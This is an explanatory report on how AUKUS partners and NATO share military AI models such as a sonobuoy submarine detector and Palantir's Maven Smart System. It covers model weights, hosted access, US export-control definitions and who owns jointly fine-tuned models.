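# Sharing military AI with allies through AUKUS and NATO, and controlling what happens to exported models

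## AUKUS, NATO and the parts of a military AI system

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a military alliance of 32 European and North American states. Through both, allied forces use artificial intelligence (AI) built by one member or by a company in one member state. But an AI model is a computer file, and a government that has sent one abroad has little control over where further copies go. How much control it can keep depends on what it sent, in what form and under which laws. This also matters to the ally receiving the model, because a supplier that keeps tight control may be able to withdraw it.

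### A partnership and an alliance

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS on 15 September 2021. According to CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, the partnership was meant to strengthen deterrence through better submarine forces and closer cooperation on advanced defence technology. Under Pillar I, Australia acquires nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced technology, and the Australian Department of Defence lists six fields: quantum technology, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, hypersonic weapons and defences against them, and autonomy and artificial intelligence.

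AUKUS contains no promise of mutual defence, and the three countries run Pillar II through their existing defence ministries. David Nockels, the official who leads Pillar II in Canberra, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026) that Australia funds its Pillar II work from its ordinary defence investment programme. He said this was deliberate because too many innovation schemes had struggled in isolation from the people who would eventually use the equipment.

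NATO is older than AUKUS and has far more of its own structure, with permanent headquarters, agencies and common budgets funded by its members. Its 1949 founding treaty commits each member to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Most of the equipment in a NATO operation still belongs to individual states, but the alliance also buys systems for its own commands. In March 2025, the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed the purchase of an AI system, Maven Smart System NATO, from the American company Palantir for the command that directs the alliance's operations, according to the agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025).

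Under AUKUS, a model passes between governments, one of which may have built it, while in NATO the customer can be the alliance itself, with staff from many countries using the model. Britain and the United States belong to both, but Australia belongs only to AUKUS and Germany only to NATO. An American permission that covers Australia does not by itself cover Germany, or vice versa.

### What a submarine-detecting model consists of

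One example of a military AI system is a model that identifies submarines from sonar recordings. Patrol aircraft drop sonobuoys, floating devices that listen underwater and radio what they pick up to the crew. Engines, waves and whales fill the recordings with noise, while a submarine's crew tries to stay quiet. The model takes in a recording and returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely it is to contain the sound of a submarine. The AUKUS countries have developed comparable algorithms together, which analyse data from all three countries' buoys. According to the Australian Department of Defence, these flew on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft in July 2025. The partners have published little about the algorithms' design, but a simple model of this kind has six parts, each of different value to a recipient.

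The training data are recordings labelled with what made the sound, such as a diesel submarine or a trawler. A recipient cannot detect anything with the data alone, but if it has code and computers it can train its own model, and it may also learn a good deal about the owner. According to a press report republished by the Australian Naval Institute, even close intelligence partners guard their sonobuoy data because the data show what a country's sensors can pick up, where it has put them and which vessels it is following. Labels are also hard to produce, since somebody must have known what made each sound. Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a proprietary set.

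Training code is the program that turns data into a model. The model is a function f(x, w), where x is a recording and w is a long list of numbers called weights. The code starts with arbitrary weights, compares f(x, w) with each recording's label (1 for a submarine, 0 for anything else), and adjusts w slightly each time to bring the two closer. The basic algorithms are usually open source, as Brockmann points out, so a recipient of the code alone gains little beyond the owner's methods for cleaning up a sonar signal.

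The weights stay fixed after training. Brockmann describes them as essentially the model's "knowledge". Anyone who has the weights and can run them has a working copy of the model. Running them also requires the formula f, which is often a standard published design, but not the training data or the owner's consent. The holder can make more copies, or produce a derived model by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on new recordings, perhaps from its own coastal waters. An adversary could also play recordings of its own submarines to the model to find out which ones go undetected. The file can be small. A sound classifier with ten million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 40 megabytes, about as much as ten songs.

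Ordinary software cuts the buoy's signal into segments, passes them to the model and raises an alert when the model's output exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.8. Without the weights, this software can't analyse the signal, but a recipient can add its own model and learn something about the owner's data formats and procedures. The computers, whether on the aircraft or in a data centre, are even less specific to the system, because they run whatever their holder loads onto them.

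Outputs are the alerts a model produces, such as a report of a probable submarine at a given place and time. A recipient can act on an alert immediately and without technical skill, but it cannot produce the next one, and it depends on the sender for how soon it is told and how much. The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, raises this issue about AUKUS maritime surveillance, where access rules determine who watches a live feed and who gets a briefing afterwards. However, a recipient that collects enough outputs, together with the recordings they came from, can train an imitation of the model, a process engineers call distillation.

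### Three ways of sharing it

An owner that hands over the weights gives its ally the most freedom to use the model. An Australian crew can run it far out at sea, without a network link and without telling anyone in Washington what the crew is listening to. The owner gives up most of its technical control with the first copy and has to rely on law and trust, unless it has built a safeguard into the file or the hardware. Outsiders cannot always tell whether an ally holds the weights. Dstl (2023), the British defence ministry's research laboratory, reported that algorithms from the UK had processed data aboard American patrol aircraft. The Americans could have received a file that their engineers can open and retrain, or a sealed unit that they can only switch on.

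With hosted access, the weights stay on a computer controlled by the supplier or a host it trusts. The Australian crew sends a recording over a network and gets an alert back. The supplier can log requests, correct the model for all users at once, and close an account. The drawbacks for the ally are that its recordings, and whatever they reveal, pass through someone else's computer, and that it needs a connection, which a patrol aircraft in wartime may lose or may cut to hide. Laws written for shipments are also hard to apply to hosted access, because the user benefits from the model without the model moving. SIPRI has published a similar argument about spyware that vendors offer as a cloud service.

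In joint development the allies make the model together, so it is less clear who owns it. If three countries each contribute recordings, all the recordings shape the same w, and no country can afterwards pick out and withdraw the numbers that came from its own data. Each has a fair claim to a copy and some reason to object when another partner wants to pass the model on. A law firm's overview on Mondaq lists data sharing and intellectual property among the questions that technology transfer under AUKUS raises.

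Partners can also start with one form and move to another. Nockels described stages for the equipment that their undersea drones will carry. In the first stage, each country develops its own items and offers to sell them to the other two. In later stages, the three develop and produce items together.

### Export, onward transfer, diversion and diffusion

Suppose an American company has trained the sonar model for the US Navy, and the US State Department controls it as a military item under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). (Separate legal tests determine whether a given model falls under ITAR.) If the company sends the weights to the Australian air force, that is an *export*, which § 120.50 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines to include any shipment or transmission of a military item out of the United States. If the company shows technical data about the model to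 a British engineer at its own office in Rhode Island, it has made a "deemed export", even though nothing has left the country.

Australia then sends a copy to the Royal Air Force. This is a *reexport*, the sending of an item of US origin from one foreign country to another. *§ 120.51* of the Code of Federal Regulations also covers deemed reexports, so an Australian laboratory makes a reexport when it releases technical data to a Canadian citizen on its staff, even if the data stays in Australia.

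Under *§ 120.52* of the Code of Federal Regulations, a *retransfer* is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, and even a temporary loan to a third party counts. The Australian air force makes a retransfer if it gives the model to an Australian drone manufacturer, or if it keeps the model but starts using it to track fishing boats. The second case is easy to overlook because no file moves.

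The US Commerce Department has a parallel set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for items with both civilian and military uses. Its export control bureau, BIS, defines "export" and "reexport" in much the same way in *§ 734.13 Export* and *§ 734.14 Reexport*. The EAR's deemed exports and reexports cover technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program. The Commerce Department calls a move within one foreign country an "in-country transfer".

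Some movements fall outside the ITAR definitions. If the Australian aircraft flies to an exercise in Malaysia with the model aboard, this is not a reexport under the Code of Federal Regulations, provided that the same authorised forces keep possession and neither the user nor the use changes. Encryption can have a similar effect, because under the rules printed with the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.55 Access Information* (2022), a person who can reach technical data only in properly encrypted form has not received an export. The same section calls decryption keys, network access codes and passwords "access information", and when a model travels as an encrypted file, controlling access to the key matters more than controlling access to the file.

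*Onward transfer* means passing a received item to another user or country, and it covers both reexport and retransfer. It may be lawful. *Diversion* is the unlawful, or at least unwanted, case in which an item reaches a user or a use that the exporting state did not authorise. For example, the drone manufacturer might sell the sonar model to a foreign navy, or an employee might carry it out on a memory stick. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability to more holders by any route, authorised or not. Every approved export of the sonar model adds to diffusion, and so does a rival navy that reads a published paper and trains a similar model from scratch. Diversion can also occur without diffusion. If the air force uses the model on fishing boats without permission, the use is unauthorised but the number of holders stays the same.

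### Why allies share, and why owners hesitate

Forces that fight together need compatible tools and a consistent view of the battlefield. If a British and an Australian aircraft followed the same submarine with different models, one model might give it a score of 0.85 and the other 0.6. The first crew would report a contact, the second would fly on, and their commander would have to guess which to believe. Ministers of the three AUKUS countries had this sort of problem in mind in December 2023, when they undertook to deploy common algorithms that process data from each nation's sonobuoys, as MarineLink's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Agree to Bolster Security* records. The drawback of a common model is that both aircraft will miss any submarine it fails to detect.

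The same reasoning applies to equipment. The UK Government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* promises that the Royal Navy will be able to fit American and Australian sensors and weapons to its undersea drones. Allies also save money by developing equipment once instead of separately, and with AI they gain each other's data, which may be worth more. Each navy has recorded different submarines in different seas, so a model trained on all of their recordings should handle more of what it encounters.

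Nockels said in 2026 that the partners move faster together than any of them could alone, and Dstl's lead scientist on the sonobuoy work said much the same in 2023. Both were speaking of their own programme, and the record is more mixed. According to a Royal Australian Air Force briefing in mid-2026, the jointly developed submarine-detection algorithms had not yet reached the Royal Air Force's P-8s. Bryce Barros warns in *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a brief from the Canberra think tank ASPI, that a successful experiment does not by itself deliver a capability to the military. He would judge Pillar II by how long it takes to get from an agreed need to first use.

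Despite these gains, the owner cannot recall a copy of a model the way it can recall hardware. An American inspector can ask to see a torpedo with a given serial number, and if Australia sends it back, Australia no longer has it. But Australia could return the sonar model and still have it on a backup disk, in the drone manufacturer's test rig, or inside a derived model that has been trained further and no longer matches the original file. The owner might not notice a new copy either. Brockmann observes that transfers of software and data are much less visible to export control authorities than shipments of goods, so enforcement has to rely on special procedures such as audits with digital forensics.

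The supplier does regain a little control over time. Navies build new submarines and make old ones quieter, so a sonar model that nobody retrains will miss more of them each year. An ally that has the weights but no new recordings can keep its copy permanently, but the copy will slowly go out of date, and the ally will want the next version from the same supplier.

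## AUKUS: three states pool data, models and platforms

An ally that helps build a model can also help build the next version, so it depends less on a single supplier. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have been testing this form of sharing since 2023 in joint trials under AUKUS Pillar II. Nearly all published accounts of these trials come from the three governments or from participants and contain very few performance figures, but they give a fair idea of what the partners exchange.

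### The trials

Dstl organised the first AI and autonomy trial at Upavon in southern England on 28 April 2023. According to the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*, the three countries combined their AI-equipped systems in one swarm, a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with each other. The swarm detected and tracked military targets in real time. The department called this the first use of jointly developed AI on the partners' autonomous systems for a surveillance mission. It did not name the vehicles or say whose data went into the models.

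The department also reported that the partners exchanged AI models at Upavon and retrained models in flight. It did not explain how they retrained them, but one common method starts with someone on the ground marking an object the model missed, such as a tank under a camouflage net, in the drone's pictures. A computer then fine-tunes the model on the marked pictures, and a radio link carries the new weights back to the drone. If a British team marks the pictures and an Australian drone receives the weights, both countries have contributed to the model before the drone lands.

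The partners continued this work as Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT). In 2024 they took it to Project Convergence Capstone 4, a multinational experiment in the United States. GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems* describes a simulated strike there. A British RedKite drone searched for an opposing force and adjusted its search as data came in. A second drone took high-resolution pictures to confirm what the first had found. An "AI officer" in the operations centre checked the information and authorised an Australian XT-8 drone to carry out the strike.

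An add-on for the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application, linked the drones to the operations centre. The US Air Force Research Laboratory later planned to distribute it more widely. If the add-on contains no detection model, a recipient learns much less from it than from a detection model's weights.

All three countries supplied AI tools and autonomy software for these flights, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), and a team on the ground worked on the models that detected targets. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official then responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, said the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems only on American operational data. This is plausible, since a model trained only on pictures of American deserts may do badly in Australian bush. The partners could check this by training one model on American data and another on data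 from all three countries, then testing both on new pictures from each country. Their public accounts contain no such comparison.

The July 2025 flight of the sonobuoy algorithms took place during Exercise Talisman Sabre in Australia. In December 2023, the ministers had planned to share the data with undersea systems as well as patrol aircraft, according to the UK government's *UK powers up partnership with US and Australia to strengthen security*.

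The Australian Department of Defence claims that the algorithms let forces locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. This is hard to assess without knowing the false alarm rate. Suppose a crew listens to 16 buoys and the software cuts the sound into ten-second segments. The model scores 5,760 segments an hour, and almost none contain a submarine. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the crew would get about 58 false alerts an hour and might end up slower than before. At 0.01 per cent, it would get roughly one every two hours. The partners have a good reason to keep the real performance figures secret, because an enemy could use them to work out how quiet its submarines need to be, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

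At Talisman Sabre, the partners also used RAAIT on air, land and maritime vehicles to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing in the Shoalwater Bay Training Area. One military headquarters directed personnel from all three countries, who carried out surveillance and simulated strikes. In his webinar for the Australian Department of Defence, David Nockels said the three countries had developed the models together. He did not say how much data each country had contributed or how many targets the models found.

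The partners have published less about AI in their 2026 trials. In March they flew drones at Salisbury Plain in England and exchanged mission and sensor data in near real time through a shared command hub. In July they took undersea vehicles to Hawaii for RIMPAC, a multinational naval exercise, and practised protecting undersea infrastructure. The Australian Department of Defence makes no claim about AI in its account of RIMPAC. Some of the vehicles were remotely operated, and an autonomous vehicle can follow a programmed route without a trained model. RIMPAC is therefore evidence that the partners operate undersea equipment together, but not that they shared a model there.

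### What "interchangeable" means

Sablon told GPS World that each nation used to build separate models from its own datasets and run them on its own platforms. Under RAAIT, she said, the three can use any combination of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms. If each country has one dataset, one model design and one type of drone, the old arrangement produces three systems, while combining them freely produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The partners can also pool datasets before training. There are seven ways to choose one, two or all three datasets, which raises the total to 7 × 3 × 3 = 63. At least two countries contribute to 60 of these systems.

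Interchangeability is more demanding than interoperability, which requires only that different systems can exchange information and work together. British and Australian aircraft are interoperable if they can send each other alerts, while their models are interchangeable if the British crew can replace its own model with the Australian one and continue the patrol.

To switch between the two models, a crew needs both to accept the same input. Suppose the Australian model is built for 10,000 sound measurements per second and a British buoy delivers 20,000. Unless software converts the recording, the model will process each second of sound as two seconds. An engine humming at 100 hertz will then appear to hum at 50, and the model may miss the submarine. The scores also have to mean the same thing. If a score of 0.8 corresponds to a real submarine eight times out of ten with one model and five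 times out of ten with the other, the crew cannot keep the same alert threshold when it changes models.

The partners have also shared platforms without handing them over. In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled vehicles near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled vehicles off the American coast. An operations centre in Australia has controlled Excalibur, a large British undersea drone, in British waters. The owner keeps the vehicle and its software, much as a supplier keeps a model's weights under hosted access.

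Interchangeability makes each country's contribution more useful to the others, but it also spreads faults. If one partner's recordings contain errors, or someone has tampered with them, the problem can carry over into a model that all three use.

### Who owns a model with three contributors

Suppose American engineers train a sonar model with weights w₀ and send it to Australia. The Australian navy fine-tunes it on recordings from the country's northern waters, producing new weights w₁ = w₀ + Δ, where Δ is the set of changes made by the extra training. Australia then sends w₁ to Britain, and the Royal Air Force installs it on a P-8A. The AUKUS governments have not described this exact case, but their kind of interchangeability would allow it.

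Australia's contribution is Δ, the change in the model's weights, but Australia cannot do much with Δ by itself. Each small adjustment during fine-tuning depends on both the Australian recordings and the model's current weights. The recordings might move a weight by 0.15 if it starts at 0.40, ending at 0.55, but by only 0.02 if it starts at 0.70. Δ is therefore a set of corrections to one particular American model, and adding it to another model would probably make that model worse.

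The American side is in a better position because it still has w₀, which works without Australia's help. But it does not automatically receive w₁, which may now be the better model for the waters that matter most. American engineers could ask for the Australian recordings and repeat the fine-tuning themselves, but Australia might refuse, since even allies guard their sonobuoy data closely.

Britain holds a working copy of the model, though it has contributed neither weights nor recordings. Each British patrol makes new recordings, which Australia and the United States will want for the next version. Once Britain fine-tunes w₁ on these recordings, the resulting weights depend on the work of all three countries.

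Suppose Norway, which also flies P-8As and belongs to NATO but not to AUKUS, asks Britain for a copy of w₁. Britain could send the file in minutes, but American export law may require it to ask Washington first, even though the United States didn't build w₁ in its present form. Australia would also expect Britain to ask, since someone with the weights might learn something about the Australian recordings by testing which sounds the model recognises. If Australia objects, Britain could offer Norway w₀ instead, with American permission. That model is weaker in Australian waters, but this may not matter to Norway.

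Withdrawing a contribution to a shared model is harder than refusing to make one. If Australia falls out with Britain and wants its contribution back, the Royal Air Force can delete w₁ and return to w₀, as long as someone kept a copy. Engineers can make this easier by storing the changes in a separate file, called an adapter, instead of altering the original weights. Removing the adapter then restores the American model exactly. Australia would still have to trust Britain to delete every copy of the adapter, and any British model trained from w₁ would remain.

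A contract could settle much of this before training begins by specifying who may hold each version, who may fine-tune it and who must agree before anyone else receives it. The partners' public accounts of the trials do not describe such terms. The Australian Industry Group's *Developing industry capability and partnerships for AUKUS Pillar 2* lists intellectual property, procurement, cyber security and workforce policy among the areas where the three countries urgently need aligned reforms.

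Britain has made a more explicit promise to Ukraine. Bir (2026) reports in *UK, Ukraine sign declaration to develop 'AI-enabled armed forces'* that the two governments signed a declaration in August 2026 covering jointly developed models. In the declaration, which is not legally binding, they promised to respect each other's sovereignty over assets and data, and to share what the partnership produces with trusted allies by mutual agreement. If AUKUS followed the same rule, any one of the three partners could block Norway's request. This would protect Australia's recordings, but decisions would have to wait for the slowest government.

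### Payloads for undersea drones

On 30 May 2026, the three defence ministers announced the first Pillar II "signature project" in Singapore. According to the US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*, the partners will develop payloads and enabling systems for their uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. They want the project to support tasks such as protecting seabed infrastructure, surveillance, strikes, logistics and hunting submarines. The ministers also promised to narrow the list of technologies excluded from the AUKUS exemption.

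The UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) defines a payload as a system that a vehicle carries for its mission, such as a sensor, a navigation system or a weapon. Enabling systems help vehicles share information and work together. In the first phase, the three countries still develop payloads separately. Each concentrates on a different type of effect, and all three should be able to fit one another's payloads. The partners also plan shared standards and common control systems.

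Leaving joint development to the later phases postpones the ownership problem. Each first-phase payload has an identifiable national supplier, and the other two countries buy it, which is closer to ordinary arms trade than to the mixed model above. In June 2026 the partners were still finalising the list of payloads, according to the Australian Department of Defence. Nockels said Australia would concentrate on items already under consideration for its own forces, using companies it already worked with. This should save time. It also means some of the first deliveries might have existed without AUKUS, although they might not have fitted British and American drones.

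Neither the joint statement nor the fact sheet mentions AI, but it is reasonable to infer that some payloads will use it. *AUKUS pillar two lunges for an operational capability*, an opinion article in Baird Maritime, lists sonar, optical and radio sensors as likely payloads, and perhaps mines and torpedoes under human control. A drone with sonar needs some way to decide which sounds to report, because water blocks most radio signals and underwater sound links are slow. One microphone taking 10,000 two-byte measurements per second produces 160,000 bits per second, whereas a sound link over several kilometres may carry only a few thousand. The drone could not send everything it records, but it could easily send a short alert generated by a model on board.

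The P-8A algorithms would be a natural starting point for such a model. But none of the three governments has announced that the payloads will use them, and engineers would probably have to fine-tune them first, because a drone's microphones and motor noise differ from a sonobuoy's. Other payloads might not need a trained model. A mine can use a fixed threshold for sound or magnetism, and a supply container needs no detection system.

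In September 2026, Britain and the United States fired a heavyweight torpedo from Excalibur, an uncrewed undersea vessel, in British waters, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*. The test combined equipment from all three partners, as the United States and Australia had developed the torpedo and Excalibur was built in Plymouth. The British government called it the first time either country had launched a torpedo from such a vessel. Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a London defence think tank, told AFP that it was "noteworthy" because the drone had gone beyond surveillance, according to Gulf News' *US torpedo test-fired from UK sea drone for first time*. Neither account reports that AI chose or tracked the target.

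### A British-American partnership on AI and autonomy

The same British announcement introduced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. The UK Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the US Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office will run it. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* describes the taskforce, a new unit, as a way to get AI tools to the armed forces.

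According to the UK government, the UK-US AI partnership will speed up the delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities". The government expects it to help Britain detect threats to its critical infrastructure, from sea lanes to air space, using AI developed in both countries. The announcement contains no terms for exchanging data or model weights, and no rule on who will own jointly made models. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) adds that the government had not published a detailed timetable, a spending commitment or a list of projects. At that stage, it was an agreement to work together, and outsiders could not tell whether the two countries would share models in any of the ways the AUKUS partners have.

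Australia is not a party, although the British government says the work will build on AUKUS technology. That may include the sonobuoy algorithms, which Australia helped to make and which would be useful for watching sea lanes. If so, Britain and the United States might need Australia's consent to reuse them, depending on terms the three countries have not published.

### Whether Pillar II has delivered

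Dean and Nason (2025) called Pillar II "a solution in search of a problem". They argued that the three governments had started with ambitions in many technologies instead of selected strategic needs, and had little to show for it. Abraham Denmark had advised the US Secretary of Defense on AUKUS and praised the Upavon trial as a critical step. He and Charles Edel later warned that Pillar II's priority areas were "too broad and unfocused", according to The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused*. Baird Maritime reported that John Healey, the British Defence Secretary, admitted when he announced the signature project that the partners had "talked too much and delivered too little".

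In the Australian Department of Defence webinar, Nockels said the claim of no progress "could not be further from the truth" and that much of the work is classified. He listed public trials from the previous year, including a late-2025 exercise off eastern Australia where the partners tested about 30 capabilities from industry and adapted them on the spot. He also cited more than 275 submissions to a competition on undersea communications and control.

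The list is good evidence that the partners are working together, but weaker evidence that crews can do anything new, because an exercise can involve 30 new systems without any of them entering service. The dispute is hard to settle because some classified systems may already be in use. Outsiders cannot count them, and a government with little to show could also claim that its results were secret.

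Some of Pillar II's defenders accept part of the criticism. *Patience please AUKUS Pillar 2 is indeed making progress*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, argues that the partners have made substantial progress in preparing for later cooperation, but acknowledges that Pillar II lacks clear measures of success and a new jointly developed capability. The centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) recommends applying AI and autonomy to problems the forces already have, such as matching China's larger numbers or supplying troops under attack. It proposes a joint version of Replicator, an American programme for fielding thousands of cheap uncrewed systems, as a natural next step after the RAAIT trials.

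Bryce Barros proposes a different procedure in his December 2026 brief for ASPI. The partners would start with a shared operational problem and agree on what a solution must achieve. They would then check whether existing or planned equipment, better interoperability or a change in how they operate could solve it, and experiment only where a gap remained. He would judge Pillar II by how long a capability takes to go from agreed need to first use and how well it meets the agreed requirements, not just by the number of initiatives or demonstrations.

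The sonobuoy algorithms come closer to meeting Barros's test than most of the public AI work, because they started from a recognisable problem, which was that crews had too much sound to process. Nineteen months after the ministers announced the plan, the algorithms flew on the Australian P-8A, but after about two and a half years they had still not reached the Royal Air Force's P-8A. Outsiders cannot apply the other half of the test, how well the algorithms perform, because the partners have not published a detection requirement.

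The signature project will be easier to check, at least in part, because it has a delivery date and outsiders may learn whether an Australian payload works on a British drone, even if the payload's detection range stays secret. The Baird Maritime article calls the 2027 target "a big if". Shephard Media's *Five years on* reports that the governments have not said publicly which project will follow it.

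## NATO: a common purchase used by 32 states

The AUKUS partners build models and pass them to each other. In 2025, NATO instead bought a finished product from an American company and installed it in its headquarters. This is common procurement, in which the member states agree on a purchase, a NATO agency signs the contract, and staff from across the alliance use the product. A small country with no AI programme can use the system through the officers it sends to NATO commands, and no member has to share a model with another.

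### From purchase to full operation

The product, Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon replaced it. The original Maven searched surveillance video for targets. Maven Smart System instead combines separate military databases into one that staff can search, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*.

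*NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) reported that the allies had agreed to buy Palantir's Maven system without competing bids. NCIA, NATO's communications agency, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out the requirement, and counted it among the fastest procurements in NATO's history. NCIA bought the system for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Mons, Belgium. An opinion column in Adevărul, *Cine controlează algoritmii care schimbă războiul* (2026), attributes the direct purchase to the lack of a comparable European system.

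NATO and Palantir have not published the contract. DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system* reports that they did not disclose its value or comment on its terms. The Adevărul column says the arrangement runs until 2030, but NCIA's announcement gives no end date. Without the text, outsiders cannot check how many installations NATO may run, whether it may give a member state a copy, or what it may keep when the contract ends.

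NATO staff first used the system in an exercise in May 2025. That August, more than 100 people took part in training at the Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, which directs NATO's largest exercises. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who leads SHAPE's Task Force Maven, expected the next big exercise to be the first real test (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). By March 2026, SHAPE and the joint force command at Brunssum in the Netherlands had the system, and the command at Norfolk, Virginia, expected it in April or May. Norfolk's deputy commander said NATO was still only beginning to understand what the system could do for it (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

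On 22 June 2026, the system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. Four days later, NCIA confirmed in a letter that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared the system for the alliance's classified network. SHAPE announced both decisions at the end of June but gave no date for the board's. SHAPE still planned to extend the system across its subordinate headquarters, so "full" described the software more than its reach. By mid-2026 the system had more than 10,000 users, David told AFCEA, a military communications association, in the interview *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

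### How reports become a common picture

*Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), a set of slides by SHAPE's chief data officer, shows three layers. The bottom layer is data from member states, NATO's own commands, and public and commercial sources. The middle layer is a shared vocabulary, which engineers call an ontology, and the top layer is the applications that staff use.

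Suppose a Polish drone crew reports ten tanks near a bridge, using the word *czołg*, and a German analyst finds eight on a satellite image of the same place and calls each a *Kampfpanzer*. The ontology defines an object type called "tank", with a position, a time and the unit it belongs to, and the software files both reports under it. An officer who searches for tanks near the bridge then finds both reports.

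But the two reports may describe some of the same vehicles. If six tanks appear in both, the true total is 10 + 8 − 6 = 12, and an officer who adds the reports will prepare for 18. Gustave lists software that looks for probable duplicates even when spellings and naming conventions differ.

An AI image model can mark vehicles in a satellite picture, and Gustave's slides list the French company Safran AI as one of the model suppliers. A language model can read a written intelligence report, pick out the people, places and equipment in it, and suggest how they are connected. SHAPE uses this to draft an enemy order of battle, a list of the enemy's units and how they are organized.

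If a model misreads one report, every headquarters that uses the picture can see a tank that isn't there. The system therefore keeps a record, called data lineage, of where each piece of information came from and which application changed it. David explains in NITECH, NCIA's magazine, that analysts can use this record to check the source behind an AI recommendation. The record helps once someone suspects an error, but it doesn't show how often the models are wrong, and the public accounts of the system contain no error rates.

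The picture also covers NATO's own forces. Gustave describes combining data from all 32 members to show a commander which units could carry out a plan. A state that reports honestly may also reveal to its allies how many of its tanks don't work.

Exercise planners also use the system to draft storylines and propose the opposing side's next move, then edit what it produces. In May 2026, two NATO training centres were still preparing to measure whether this saved time, according to Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026).

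### Who holds the software and the models

David told AFCEA that NATO owns all its data, runs the system on its own servers in its own data centre, and controls every update. Fiona Bradley of Palantir said that NATO also owns the software and that NATO personnel operate it. Both have a reason to stress NATO's control, because many European politicians worry about depending on Palantir. Bradley's claim about ownership is ambiguous, because NATO could own the source code and be free to change it, or own only a licence to run a finished program. A licence is more usual for a commercial product, but only the contract could confirm which NATO has.

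Palantir engineers worked with NATO programmers and analysts to help prepare exercise material in 2025. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told Reuters that each customer decides whether Palantir staff help run Maven, and that the system can work without them, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*.

The language models come from other companies. Gustave's slides list two deployed models, Mistral Small from the French company Mistral AI and Llama from the American company Meta. Both companies have published weights for models in these families, so NATO can run copies itself without sending secret reports to either company. If David's description of the servers is right, NATO holds these weights. Unless NATO has fine-tuned them on classified data, a thief who copied them would gain little, because anyone can download the same or similar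 files. It is unclear from the public accounts whether NATO has done so.

According to the Joint Warfare Centre, the platform supports any AI model, and NATO plans to add more. Task Force Maven held an industry day in November 2025 and has since integrated technology from French, German, Finnish and British companies. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reports that NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, then chose ten more companies from 425 applications to build prototypes. One of them, the British simulation company Hadean (2026), says that each company received €100,000 and that the work will end with demonstrations in December 2026.

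Suppose a Finnish company offers NATO a model that recognises damaged runways. It could run the model on its own servers and give NATO access, or give NATO a copy to install. A classified network normally has no open connection to a company's servers, so a model that handles secret images would probably have to run inside the network. The company would then have given its weights to one host, and officers from 32 countries could use the results. NATO has not published the terms for such deals, including whether it may keep a prototype's weights after the demonstration.

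### A login, a national copy or only the outputs

An Estonian officer posted to a NATO command can receive a login with permissions that depend on the officer's job. Estonia's defence ministry can receive outputs, such as a map or a summary, if NATO sends them. A national copy would be a separate installation that Estonia ran on its own computers for its own forces. None of the public accounts describe the NATO purchase as including one, so a state that wants its own copy apparently has to make its own arrangement with Palantir.

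Reports about "NATO adopting Maven" often blur this difference. It is clearest in the case of Germany, which takes part in the alliance's system but has not adopted Maven for its own forces. In April 2026, the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven. He told the newspaper Handelsblatt it was unthinkable that a private company's employees should have access to a national military database, according to TVN24. Yet the German general who commands NATO's Joint Warfare Centre praised the alliance's system after testing it in an exercise.

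It is unclear how many member states have bought Maven themselves. A SHAPE representative told Rozouvan in 2025 that Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations", but the published report does not name them. The phrase could cover American forces based in those countries as well as governments that had bought the product. Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, citing The Times, reported in July 2026 that Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands had decided to adopt Palantir's products, which may not include Maven. The Dutch House of Representatives had already called for an alternative to Palantir within two years. Polish soldiers have tried Maven during exercises with American forces, but that would not require Poland to buy it.

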